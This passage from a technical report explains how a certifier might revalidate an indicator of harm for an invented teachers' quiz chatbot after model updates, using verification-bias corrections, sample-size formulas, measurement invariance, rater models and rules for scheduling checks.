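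Somebody also has to find out which classrooms are harmed. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods without such labels need assumptions about the model that are hard to check. Their own method combines a few true labels with many guesses, which are easier to obtain. Suppose a language model guesses from the logs which of the 200 classrooms are harmed, and by its guesses the indicator is wrong in 10% of them. Fieldworkers visit another 20 classrooms and find the indicator wrong in six (30%), while the language model's guesses would have given three (15%). The guesses understate the error rate by 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10% + 15% = 25%. With only 20 visits, this estimate is very uncertain. The correction keeps it right on average even if the guesses are bad, and good guesses make it tighter than an estimate from the visits alone.

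None of these guarantees covers what happens next, so a year without an alarm doesn't mean the indicator will work next term. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) acknowledges that unpredictable shifts limit the assurance such monitoring can give.

### When an update changes more than the developer declared

Sometimes a developer announces an update but doesn't know everything it changes. Usama and Qadir designed a test for this case. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of request the update is meant to affect, such as requests for chemistry quizzes. The developer then publishes a hash of this declaration, called the "change envelope". The hash is a digital fingerprint that would expose any later alteration.

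After training, the auditor samples real requests from outside the envelope, gives each one to the old and new models, and counts how often their decisions differ. Nobody has to judge which decision is right. The certificate states that the two models' decisions differ on no more than a set share of requests outside the envelope. With a tolerance of 2% and an error rate of 5%, an update that changes more than 2% of these decisions has at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

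Suppose an update changes nothing outside its envelope. If it had changed 2% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 149 samples would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who commits to 149 samples and looks only at the end could therefore rule out a 2% change at the 5% significance level. Usama and Qadir prove that no valid sequential test can use far fewer samples on average.

Their main test needs 451. It lets the auditor look at any time and choose the tolerance afterwards. In betting terms, it spreads its stake evenly over every possible rate of change from 0% to 100%, and so loses most of the stake on rates that turn out to be far too high. After *t* samples without a change, the stake against a rate of 2% is

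1 ÷ ((*t* + 1) × 0.98^*t*)

This value is 19.7 after 450 samples and just over 20 after 451, when the auditor can issue the certificate. If the auditor fixes the 2% beforehand, a test that puts half its weight on no change and the rest on rates below 2% needs only 172 samples. The main test needs more mostly because it doesn't require the auditor to name a rate in advance. Updates that do change something take longer to certify. At a true rate of 1%, the main test needed a median of 2,340 samples in simulation.

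Usama and Qadir gave one 7-billion-parameter model extra training on medical questions, and it changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a check of average accuracy would have missed the changes. None of the updates they trained with LoRA, a common low-compute method, passed even at a 5% tolerance. When they also trained the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts, all six medical, legal and policy updates that they retrained this way passed at 5%, after 200 to 1,750 samples.

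This test would be of limited use for the quiz chatbot. It works for outputs such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question. In open-ended chat, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, so no update could pass. A draft quiz is much more like a chat reply than a single letter. The auditor could still test something narrower, such as whether the chatbot returns one draft or two.

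The average change can also be low when behavior changes completely for a few users. One update in the study changed 5.3% of decisions overall but about 90% of those in one group of prompts. If short requests made up 2% of the quiz chatbot's traffic, the chatbot could treat every one of them differently after an update and still meet a 2% tolerance. Many of the harmed teachers type short requests, so the auditor would have to test those separately, as Usama and Qadir recommend for any group that matters.

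Even a pass doesn't show whether the update is harmful, because the check counts any change outside the envelope against the update, including a beneficial one, and ignores harmful changes inside it. For an indicator, a pass can show at most that the model's side of the relation has hardly changed on the sampled requests, and the teachers' side may still have changed.

### What would justify a threshold of 30%?

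Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a much simpler trigger. Their example is Air Sight, a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. They would require recertification if its accuracy fell below a set level, if its operating conditions changed substantially, or if the distribution of its data or the architecture of its model changed by more than 30%. When they added noise to the test images, the model's predictions drifted by less than 30%, and they concluded that the system didn't need recertification.

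They don't derive the 30% figure, and they apply it to data, architecture and predictions without explaining how a 30% change in an architecture compares with a 30% change in a set of images. They consider only systems whose failure would have minor effects on the aircraft and whose models stay fixed in use, so a rough rule that a computer can check may be good enough there, but it would be a mistake to use the same figure for anything else.

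Usama and Qadir's figure of 451 samples is more rigorous in one respect, because anyone who accepts the 2% and the 5% can recompute it. But the 2% is also a choice, as are the tolerances in the other sequential tests. The mathematics determines only how much evidence a chosen threshold requires.

For the user mix, a certifier can work backwards from the accuracy the indicator needs. Suppose sensitivity is 80% among the original teachers and the certificate requires at least 70% overall. New teachers arrive, and the indicator may work less well for them. Overall sensitivity falls to 70% when

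newcomers' share of harmed classrooms = (80 − 70) ÷ (80 − sensitivity among newcomers in %)

| Sensitivity among newcomers | Share of harmed classrooms at which overall sensitivity reaches 70% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 0% | 12.5% |

A threshold of 30% would be right only if sensitivity among the newcomers were about 47%, and nobody can know that figure before visiting some of their classrooms. Until then, the certifier can defend a threshold of 12.5%, because it holds even if the indicator misses every harmed newcomer. The formula uses the newcomers' share of harmed classrooms, which the certifier can't observe directly. If harm is as common among newcomers as among the others, the certifier can use their share of all classrooms instead. If newcomers may be at greater risk, the threshold should be lower.

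For model outputs and usage, no such calculation is possible yet, because nobody has measured how far an indicator's sensitivity falls when drafts or requests change by a given amount. A certifier has to start with guessed thresholds and label them as guesses in the certificate. Each revalidation can then improve them if the certifier records how far every signal had moved beforehand and whether the indicator still worked. The record has to include revalidations that no signal triggered, because only those can show whether an indicator failed while every signal was below its threshold.

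## Testing whether the indicator still tracks harm

Once a change or a warning signal triggers revalidation, somebody has to find out which classrooms are harmed and compare the answer with the indicator's flags. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the claim at risk and fix the accuracy the indicator must reach.
2. Choose observers who don't know which classrooms the indicator flagged.
3. Send them to both flagged and unflagged classrooms.
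4. Have them look for harms that nobody has counted before.
5. Estimate sensitivity and specificity for each version and group.
6. Keep, recalibrate, restrict, replace or suspend the indicator.

Medical researchers and psychologists developed most of the methods for scans, blood tests and questionnaires, so using them on an indicator of harm from a chatbot is an extrapolation.

### Before the visits

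The two-draft screen puts the certificate's log claim and accuracy claim at risk. An auditor can check the log claim at a desk, but testing the accuracy claim of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity requires classroom visits.

The certifier should write down the required accuracy before anyone goes into the field, as it does with its triggers. Suppose the minimums are a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, as in the invented change plan.

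Observers shouldn't know which classrooms the indicator flagged. Whether a teacher has stopped exercising judgement is often debatable, and an observer who knows that a classroom wasn't flagged may give its teacher the benefit of the doubt. One member of staff can keep the list of flags, put all the classrooms in random order and give the observers only names and addresses. The observers also need a way to assess judgement that doesn't depend on edits. They might ask the teacher why each question suits the class, or hand over a draft with two wrong answers and see whether the teacher notices.

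Every classroom should get the same kind of visit, even though it would be cheaper to observe lessons in flagged classrooms and telephone the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In its example, a study of lung scans, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the gold-standard angiogram. The researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

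### Why unflagged classrooms matter

After the update, the indicator flags 32 of the 200 classrooms. The certifier sends observers to all 32 and to a random sample of 56 of the 168 unflagged classrooms.

| | Classrooms | Visited | Found harmed | Estimated harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Unflagged | 168 | 56 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 88 | 24 | 40 |

The observers visited one in three unflagged classrooms, so the 8 harmed ones they found stand for 24. Adding the 16 harmed classrooms that the indicator flagged gives 40, so its sensitivity is 16 ÷ 40 = 40%. The 48 unharmed classrooms among the 56 unflagged ones visited stand for 144. The indicator also flagged 16 unharmed classrooms, so its specificity is 144 ÷ (144 + 16) = 90%.

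Observers who visited only the flagged classrooms would have missed the failure. They would have found harm in 16 of the 32 and none of the cases the indicator missed. If the update had really cut the number of harmed classrooms to 17, with the indicator as accurate as before, they would have found harm in about 14 of the 32, too close to 16 to distinguish with any confidence. But the observers found harm in eight of the 56 unflagged classrooms, where a real improvement would have left about one.

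Multiplying by three is also essential. Using only the 88 visited classrooms would give a sensitivity of 16 ÷ 24 = 67% and a specificity of 48 ÷ 64 = 75%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test result influences who gets checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in five. The biopsied patients alone suggest a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The corrected figures are 57% and 91%, so the scan is poor at finding sick patients and good at clearing healthy ones, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

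The correction scales up the verified cases on each side of the test:

sensitivity = estimated harmed among flagged ÷ (estimated harmed among flagged + estimated harmed among unflagged)

The correction assumes that only the flag influenced which classrooms got a visit. If head teachers choose the 56, or teachers who have stopped reading their quizzes turn observers away, the eight harmed classrooms may represent many more than 24. A certifier may also want to visit classrooms that produced complaints. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for cases where several screening tests decide who gets checked, and the certifier could treat complaints as one of those tests. The certifier should record every refusal and the reason for every visit.

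### Harms that nobody has counted

Observers with a scoring guide tend to see what is in the guide, so they should spend the first part of each visit without one. They can watch a teacher plan a lesson, ask what has changed since the new screen arrived, and ask pupils what they think of their quizzes. Observers should also make a few visits to teachers who have stopped using the chatbot, since the log no longer covers them.

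Even with 88 visits, observers can miss an uncommon harm. If a new harm affects 3% of classrooms and observers always recognise it, a random sample of 88 has a 93% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 1% of classrooms, the chance is 59%.

A new harm, such as essays that the chatbot marks and no teacher reads, doesn't make the indicator less accurate for the old one. But the certificate has to list the new harm as not covered, or schools will assume that a certified chatbot is safe in that respect too.

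Open observation can also reveal that the definition of harm is out of date. Some teachers now do their thinking while writing the request and hardly edit the draft. If assessors still look for judgement only at the checking stage, they will classify these teachers as harmed and conclude that the indicator flagged them correctly.

### What precision costs

The estimate of 40% rests on eight classrooms. If there really are 24 harmed classrooms among the 168, roughly 19 random samples of 56 out of 20 will contain between four and 12 of them. Four would give a sensitivity of 57%, and 12 would give 31%. Both are well below the 70% minimum, so 88 visits are enough to reject the indicator, although they don't measure its accuracy well. (Observers who knew the flags and cleared half of the eight doubtful teachers would also have arrived at 57%.)

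Passing an indicator takes more evidence, because the certifier has to distinguish 80% from 70%. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula by Buderer. To estimate a sensitivity to within a chosen margin at 95% confidence:

harmed cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

classrooms needed = harmed cases needed ÷ share harmed

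Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires about 62 harmed classrooms (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01). If 20% of classrooms are harmed, observers have to visit about 310 chosen at random to find that many.

| Margin | Harmed cases | Classrooms if 20% are harmed | Classrooms if 5% are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 |
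| 3 points | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample. Estimating specificity takes far fewer classrooms than estimating sensitivity, because most classrooms are unharmed. If specificity is near 90%, estimating it to within ten points requires only 35 unharmed classrooms, or a total sample of about 44.

The formula treats the visited classrooms as a sample from a very large population. A certifier who visits all 200 classrooms in the example knows the indicator's accuracy in those classrooms exactly, apart from observers' mistakes. But if those classrooms are meant to represent other teachers' classrooms, the original 80%, based on 32 of 40 harmed classrooms, has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the indicator's accuracy may never have been much above 70%.

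Choosing classrooms by their flags gives a more precise estimate from the same number of visits. With 88 visits, the design above has a margin of error of about 13 points around the 40%, compared with about 17 for 88 classrooms chosen at random from the 200. The margin is smaller because every flagged classroom is visited, so sampling error comes only from the unflagged ones.

No design helps much if harm is rare. In the district of very experienced teachers, 10 of 200 classrooms are harmed, and the indicator flags eight of them. Observers who visit a third of the unflagged classrooms will find none, one or both of the other two. They will then estimate that the indicator catches 100%, 73% or 57% of harmed classrooms. The true figure is 80%, which the study can't produce, and 44% of the time the estimate will be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A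 study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem, they add, because resampling a study with no missed cases never produces one.

Making separate estimates for each version and group multiplies the sample needed. Two groups of teachers using two versions require four sets of 62 harmed cases, or about 1,240 randomly chosen classrooms at 20% prevalence. Few certifiers could study that many, so they should name in advance the one or two groups in which the indicator is most likely to fail. For the two-draft screen, those are teachers who type short requests. Medical researchers often fail to plan their sample sizes. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a review of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies in leading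 eye journals, only one of which reported calculating its sample size beforehand.

### Does the indicator mean the same thing in every group?

Psychologists met this problem when they gave a questionnaire written for one population to another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use it to argue that a language model's score on a human personality test may not measure personality. They cite the definition of measurement invariance that Meredith gave in 1993. An instrument is invariant if

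F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the true level of the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Among people with the same true level, scores should have the same distribution in every group.

For the quiz indicator, X (flagged or not) and ξ (harmed or not) each have two values, so the definition requires only that sensitivity and specificity be the same in every group. The experienced district satisfies the definition because the indicator's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as elsewhere, even though only 30% of its flags there are correct. The two-draft screen violates it because its sensitivity is 80% on one version and 40% on the next.

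Testing this directly takes classroom visits. If an indicator has several items, statisticians have a cheaper method that uses only the item scores. In confirmatory factor analysis, each item's score depends on the construct in a straight line:

item score = intercept + loading × level of the construct + noise

Suppose over-reliance runs from 0 to 4, and a teacher leaves on average 1 + 2 × over-reliance quizzes out of ten unedited. A teacher at 0 leaves one unedited and a teacher at 4 leaves nine. If a new version writes better drafts, everyone edits a little less and the intercept rises from 1 to 2. With the two-draft screen, the most reliant teachers click instead of leaving a draft alone, so the loading might fall from 2 to 1 and a teacher at 4 would leave five unedited.

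Analysts compare groups or versions in steps, each stricter than the last, as *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* describes for a children's dental questionnaire:

| Step | What must be equal | What would break it for the quiz chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the construct | Editing no longer has anything to do with the other signs |
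| Metric | Loadings | The two-draft screen |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Drafts that need fewer corrections |

Researchers can compare the average level of the construct between groups only after the scalar step. A further test checks for equal noise, but *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* notes that most studies omit it because it does not affect comparisons of averages.

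At each step, the analyst forces more of the model to be the same across groups and checks how much worse it fits. The dental study allows the CFI, a common index of fit, to change by up to 0.010. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale*, which compared ages, sexes, levels of education and waves of the same study, allows 0.02. The dental study notes that researchers don't agree on the best indices or limits. *Eastern African expressions of suffering*, which tested an inventory of trauma symptoms in four countries, reports full metric invariance although its indices disagreed. The CFI changed by 0.01, which was within its limit, but another index on its list changed by 0.02, twice the stated limit. A certifier using such tests should therefore choose the index and the limit before seeing the data.

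When the scalar step fails, researchers often let the intercepts of a few items differ and keep the rest equal. A certifier could do the same and stop relying on the items whose intercepts changed. But the tests compare the items only with one another, not with the harm, so if every item weakens together, the change can look like a fall in over-reliance. The tests also can't check a single-item indicator such as the quiz count, because there are no other items to compare it with. They are useful for deciding where to send observers first, but they can't replace the visits.

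### Separating strict judges from bad cases

The observers may have changed since the original fieldwork. The two reviewers of the interview agent Zara differed by 0.79 standard deviations on interviews from the same batches. A similar gap between old and new observers would look like a change in harm.

A family of models named after the mathematician Georg Rasch can separate the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments. For any two neighbouring answers on a scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

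log odds of the higher answer = case − item − judge − step

"Case" is how hateful the comment is, "item" is how hard it is to get a high rating on that question, "judge" is how severe the judge is, and "step" is how hard it is to move up from one answer to the next. In this model, a comment has to be more hateful before a severe judge will call it hateful.

Suppose that case minus item minus step is 0.5 for a classroom. An observer with a severity of 0 then has a 62% chance of giving the teacher the higher rating for lost judgement, and one with a severity of 1 has a 38% chance of giving the same teacher that rating. Once the model has estimated each observer's severity, the certifier can subtract it and compare the classrooms.

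This works only if observers overlap. If one observer visited every classroom under the old version and another visits every classroom under the new one, no statistical model can distinguish a more lenient observer from an improved chatbot. Some classrooms need two observers, and the new observers should also score recordings or detailed notes from the original visits. Sachdeva and Boudol had unusually strong overlap, with a reference set of 70 comments that each received more than 200 human ratings.

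A certifier might want a language model to score the notes or transcripts. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on a scale built from people's ratings, and all nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52). If that pattern holds for over-reliance, replacing an old model judge with a more capable one would reduce the number of classrooms that count as harmed, even if nothing in the classrooms had changed.

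Subtracting a single severity figure doesn't remove every bias. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give high ratings, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Severity also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted. If a model judge were similarly harsher on newly qualified teachers, the indicator would seem to work differently for them. Evaluators can test for this bias, if they think of it, by adding a term to the Rasch model for each combination of judge and group.

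Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that a scale works. In one study, language models agreed well with one another on the question about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the steps between the answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean more of what the question was meant to measure. The study covers only hate speech, mostly in English, and took one rating per comment from each model. Its general warning that a scoring guide people have validated may not work the same way for a model still applies to indicators of harm.

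### Comparing each version with the first one

A certifier that compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each update lowers the indicator's sensitivity by four percentage points, and the certifier accepts any loss of up to five. After five updates, sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, yet every update has passed. If the certifier had compared each version with the original, the second update would have failed because sensitivity had dropped eight points, to 72%.

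Real comparisons are too imprecise for either rule to work this neatly. With 62 harmed cases per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 14 points, so a comparison could not detect a four-point loss. The accumulated loss of 20 points is large enough to detect, but only by comparing against the first version.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when developers have to show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other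 by 1.25, alternating between them, so every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.

| Each update has to be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and then swings |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The original version only | 0.78 | 0.75 |
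| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| (No updates allowed) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Policies that compared each update only with the last version did not stop the steady decline. Comparing only with the original stopped it but failed in the other simulation, where the software improved from 0.70 to about 0.80 and later versions could lose much of that gain and still beat the original. Only the policies that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations. They also controlled the errors that build up over many tests, but were somewhat slower to approve real improvements.

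Feng and colleagues studied medical software, but an indicator's accuracy can decline gradually over successive updates in the same way. Comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the original requires few extra visits, because the results for earlier versions already exist. The comparison with the predecessor shows which update reduced accuracy, and the one with the original shows the total loss. Current observers should rescore some of the original recordings so that a change in how observers score is not mistaken for a change in the indicator's accuracy. The first fieldworkers therefore have to keep material detailed enough to score again, with the teachers' permission.

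The simulations mostly assume that the population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, the method that compares with every approved version ended at a sensitivity of 0.63, while the original version would have scored 0.77 by then. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this weakness with a method that learns from experience how readily to approve updates. It can also abstain from making a prediction, at a fixed penalty, when performance keeps dropping. If conditions change smoothly enough, the average error stays within a set margin of that penalty. But the method needs a new batch of correctly labelled cases at every time point, which for the quiz indicator means another round of classroom visits.

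Errors also add up over many revalidations, as they do over weekly checks. A certifier with a 5% chance of wrongly passing any one broken indicator has about a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, avoid this by dividing a fixed lifetime risk among all future tests. With a lifetime risk of 5%, and nothing set aside for errors in the reference, test number *r* would get

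5% × 6 ÷ (π² × *r*²)

The first test gets about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many versions follow. Each new version also runs beside a fixed reference analysis on newly generated data, because a version could match the reference on every stored test case and be wrong on everything else.

Sun and colleagues tested this on two changing AI systems that analyse data, one for drug studies and one for product experiments. The systems were supposed to announce a false finding at most 5% of the time. Without the checks, the rate reached 9.8% in one and 18.3% in the other, and with them it stayed at or below 4.5%. A certifier can also use the shrinking risk and fresh cases, getting the fresh cases by visiting different classrooms each time and not telling the developer which. But Sun and colleagues can simulate as many datasets as they need, whereas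 a certifier who wants stronger evidence at each revalidation has to pay for more visits.

### Choosing between five decisions

The certifier now has estimates for the new version, their margins, a comparison with earlier versions and a list of any new harms. Radiologists face a similar choice when they suspect that a diagnostic system has drifted. *RAISE* (2023) recommends a review of the system's errors, after which the hospital may retrain it, adjust its thresholds or retire it. For an indicator, there are five options:

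| Decision | When it fits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Accuracy clearly meets both minimums | Only the recorded figures |
| Recalibrate | Accuracy has changed, but the flags still separate harmed from unharmed cases and the new accuracy is well measured | The formula and the limit |
| Restrict | The indicator works for some groups or settings and fails in others | Whom the certificate covers |
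| Replace | The sign has come apart from the harm, and the fieldwork suggests a better one | The indicator |
| Suspend | Accuracy is too low or too uncertain, and nothing better is ready | The certifier stops drawing conclusions from the flags |

After the two-draft screen, keeping the indicator is out of the question, since even the hopeful estimate of 57% is below the minimum.

Recalibrating the formula can correct the estimate of harm. With a sensitivity of 40%, a flag rate of 16% gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.30 = 20% of classrooms harmed, which is correct. The limit would also have to drop from 25% to 16.4%, the flag rate that harm in 21.4% of classrooms now produces. The chatbot, at 16%, would just pass, as it did at the start. But the result is now very sensitive to small errors. If specificity were 89% instead of 90%, the same 40 harmed classrooms would produce a flag rate of 16.8%, and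 the chatbot would fail. Recalibration also doesn't help identify the 24 harmed teachers whom the indicator now misses.

The certifier could restrict the certificate to teachers who write long requests. That would leave out the teachers most likely to need protection, so it makes sense only if schools can keep everyone else from using the new screen.

Replacing the indicator is more promising. The certifier could count a quiz as edited only if the teacher typed something, which would flag the 16 harmed teachers who merely click. It might also flag careful teachers who read both drafts and pick the better one, so the new count needs its own test. In that test, the certifier has to avoid a mistake that developers often make when updating prediction models. They try several candidates, pick the one that scores best on a set of data, and cite the same score as proof that it is better. *BRIDGE*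 (Sunaryono, 2026) found that across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted in this way brought no improvement on new data. For apparent gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

Sunaryono proposes choosing the candidate on two-thirds of the data, testing it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds, and accepting the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. A certifier who tries ten definitions of "unedited" on the same 88 classrooms runs the same risk as those developers. But only 24 of the 88 classrooms were harmed, so each third would contain about eight harmed classrooms. The certifier would do better to choose the definition on the 88 and test it on classrooms nobody has visited yet.

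Until that test is complete, the certifier should suspend the indicator for the new version. This resembles the option to abstain in Feng's method, since giving no estimate has a drawback but a misleading one may be worse. The chatbot harms as many teachers as before, and suspending the indicator doesn't imply otherwise. The visits give a direct estimate that 20% of teachers are harmed, with a range of about 14% to 26%. The old limit corresponds to 21.4%, which falls within that range, so the certifier can't say whether the new version passes. Schools should stay on the certified version while the observers make further visits.

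## How often to revalidate

A certificate for the quiz chatbot also needs a date by which someone must revalidate the indicator, even if nothing has triggered a revalidation before then. If that date is too far off, schools may rely for a year on an indicator that no longer tracks harm. If it comes too soon, the certifier pays for classroom visits that find nothing new.

### Weighing the cost of a check against stale evidence

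The best interval depends on what a check costs, how much people lose by acting on old evidence, and how fast the thing being measured drifts. Zhang and Esposito, who studied the interview agent Zara, combine the three in a formula that they adapted from the design of factory control charts:

h* = √(2c ÷ (κq))

- h* is the best interval between checks, in weeks.
- c is the cost of one check.
- κ (kappa) is the loss per week for each squared standard deviation by which the estimate is wrong.
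- q is the variance of the drift in one week, which is the square of the typical weekly movement.

Checking every h weeks costs c ÷ h a week. Between checks, the expected squared error grows by q each week, so it averages qh ÷ 2 over the interval and costs κqh ÷ 2 a week:

weekly cost = c ÷ h + κqh ÷ 2

(The total also includes a constant for the error that remains right after a check.) A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when these two terms are equal, and solving for h gives the formula.

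This assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. It also assumes that the drift is as likely to go up as down, with the same variance every week, and that each check's measurement error is small compared with the drift between checks.

Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation, however frequent, has no value if its findings can't change what anyone does. Zara's reviewers produced findings every two weeks, but the firm changed the live product only three times in five months. A certifier whose committee meets once a term would gain little from monthly results.

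### Seven weeks or 29

Zara's index typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations in a week between logged deploys, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The costs here are invented. A check costs $20,000, and κ is $100,000 a week, so an estimate that is off by one standard deviation costs $100,000 a week and one that is off by 0.1 standard deviations costs $1,000 a week.

h* = √(2 × 20,000 ÷ (100,000 × 0.0074)) ≈ 7 weeks

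Fieldwork costs more than scoring recordings. The formula takes the square root of the cost, so if a check costs 16 times as much, or $320,000, the interval is four times as long, or about 29 weeks. That sum would pay for roughly 310 classroom visits at $1,000 each, the number needed to estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within ten points.

A certifier doesn't have to hit the best interval exactly. Checking twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the weekly cost by only 25%. Uncertainty about the drift matters more. The 95% interval for Zara's weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180, which gives very different schedules:

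| Typical weekly movement | Best interval if a check costs $20,000 | Best interval if a check costs $320,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | 15 weeks | 62 weeks |
| 0.086 | 7 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 0.180 | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |

Even for Zara, with 2,611 scored interviews, the data are compatible with doing expensive fieldwork anywhere from every term to every 14 months.

The loss is also hard to estimate, since few people would put a price on a teacher's lost judgement. A certifier can instead choose a schedule and calculate the loss that would justify it:

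κ = 2c ÷ (q × h²)

At Zara's rate of drift, a $320,000 check every 52 weeks is the best choice if κ is about $32,000 a week. The certifier can ask schools whether being that wrong about the chatbot would cost more than $32,000 a week. If it would, yearly checks are too infrequent.

### The five-week horizon and its weakness

Zhang and Esposito ask how long it takes for uncertainty about Zara to grow as large as a change that matters. They set that change at 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the shift around the April deploy, which was the largest at any deploy. They don't calculate a best interval for Zara because they know neither the full cost of a batch nor the loss.

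horizon = (0.20² − variance left after the last batch) ÷ q ≈ (0.040 − 0.003) ÷ 0.0074 = 5 weeks

Zhang and Esposito therefore estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm would not know whether Zara had shifted again by as much as it did in April. The 95% interval for the drift gives a range of one to 21 weeks for this estimate.

The horizon leaves out the cost of a check, so it is not a recommended interval. In the invented case, the best interval for expensive fieldwork is nearly six times as long as the horizon, and by the end of that interval the typical error would be about 0.47 standard deviations. The formula finds the cheapest schedule, but that schedule may leave the certifier knowing very little for months.

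A more serious objection is that Zara's index moved in a few steps. The unlogged jump of 0.34 in late May alone would produce a typical weekly movement of about 0.078 over the 19 weeks of the study, close to the 0.086 that Zhang and Esposito estimated. Without that jump and the deploys, the estimated drift is zero, and under the formula the index would never need checking again. A firm that collected its data in a quieter half-year might have reached that conclusion. Zhang and Esposito accept that the five-week figure shouldn't be read as a smooth forecast.

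The formula uses only the variance, so it can handle steps that arrive at random and at a steady average rate. But because old evidence is as good as new between steps and may be useless after a large one, a certifier gets more from spending on detecting steps quickly than on checking at even intervals. Zara's critical failure rate seems to have changed more gradually. Twelve weeks after the last batch, the uncertainty about that rate would be 2.9 percentage points, compared with a variation of only about four points during the whole study.

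### How fast does an indicator go stale?

All these figures describe how fast an AI agent's reliability drifts. A certifier needs to know how fast the indicator's sensitivity and specificity drift, and there seems to be no published estimate of that for any indicator of harm. The agent's drift can't be used to estimate the indicator's, because a chatbot can improve steadily while the indicator stays accurate, and the two-draft screen halved the indicator's sensitivity without changing how many teachers were harmed.

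Some researchers have proposed a curve without the data to fit it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write about the confidence that a decision about an AI system is justified by the evidence for it. As an illustration, they let it decay exponentially:

confidence now = starting confidence × e^(−λ × time elapsed)

If a certifier starts 95% confident and requires at least 80%, it must revalidate within 17 weeks at a decay rate λ of 1% a week, or within 34 weeks at 0.5%. Srivastava and Sah suggest that evidence might last for years for a stable classifier but only weeks for an AI agent in a shifting market, though they estimate no rates. They also acknowledge that real decay is often sudden, which the curve does not capture. The curve also falls towards zero, although by their own account confidence should fall only to the level justified without any evidence. Their advice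 to set the interval by the measured rate of decay rather than by calendar convention is sensible, but nobody can follow it yet for an indicator of harm.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) argues that different claims go stale at different speeds, though he uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and estimates no decay rate. A ranking of models may change with the next release, while a finding about how people adopt a tool may last longer, though it still depends partly on the model. The quiz indicator combines both kinds of claim because it depends on how teachers exercise judgement, which may change slowly, and on how the chatbot presents drafts and logs edits, which can change overnight.

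A certifier can start to estimate the drift from its own revalidations. Suppose sensitivity was 80% in one round and 70% in the next, a year later, and each figure has a standard error of five points. Some of the ten-point difference is probably chance, so the certifier subtracts the expected contribution of chance before dividing by the number of weeks:

q ≈ (10² − 5² − 5²) ÷ 52 ≈ 1

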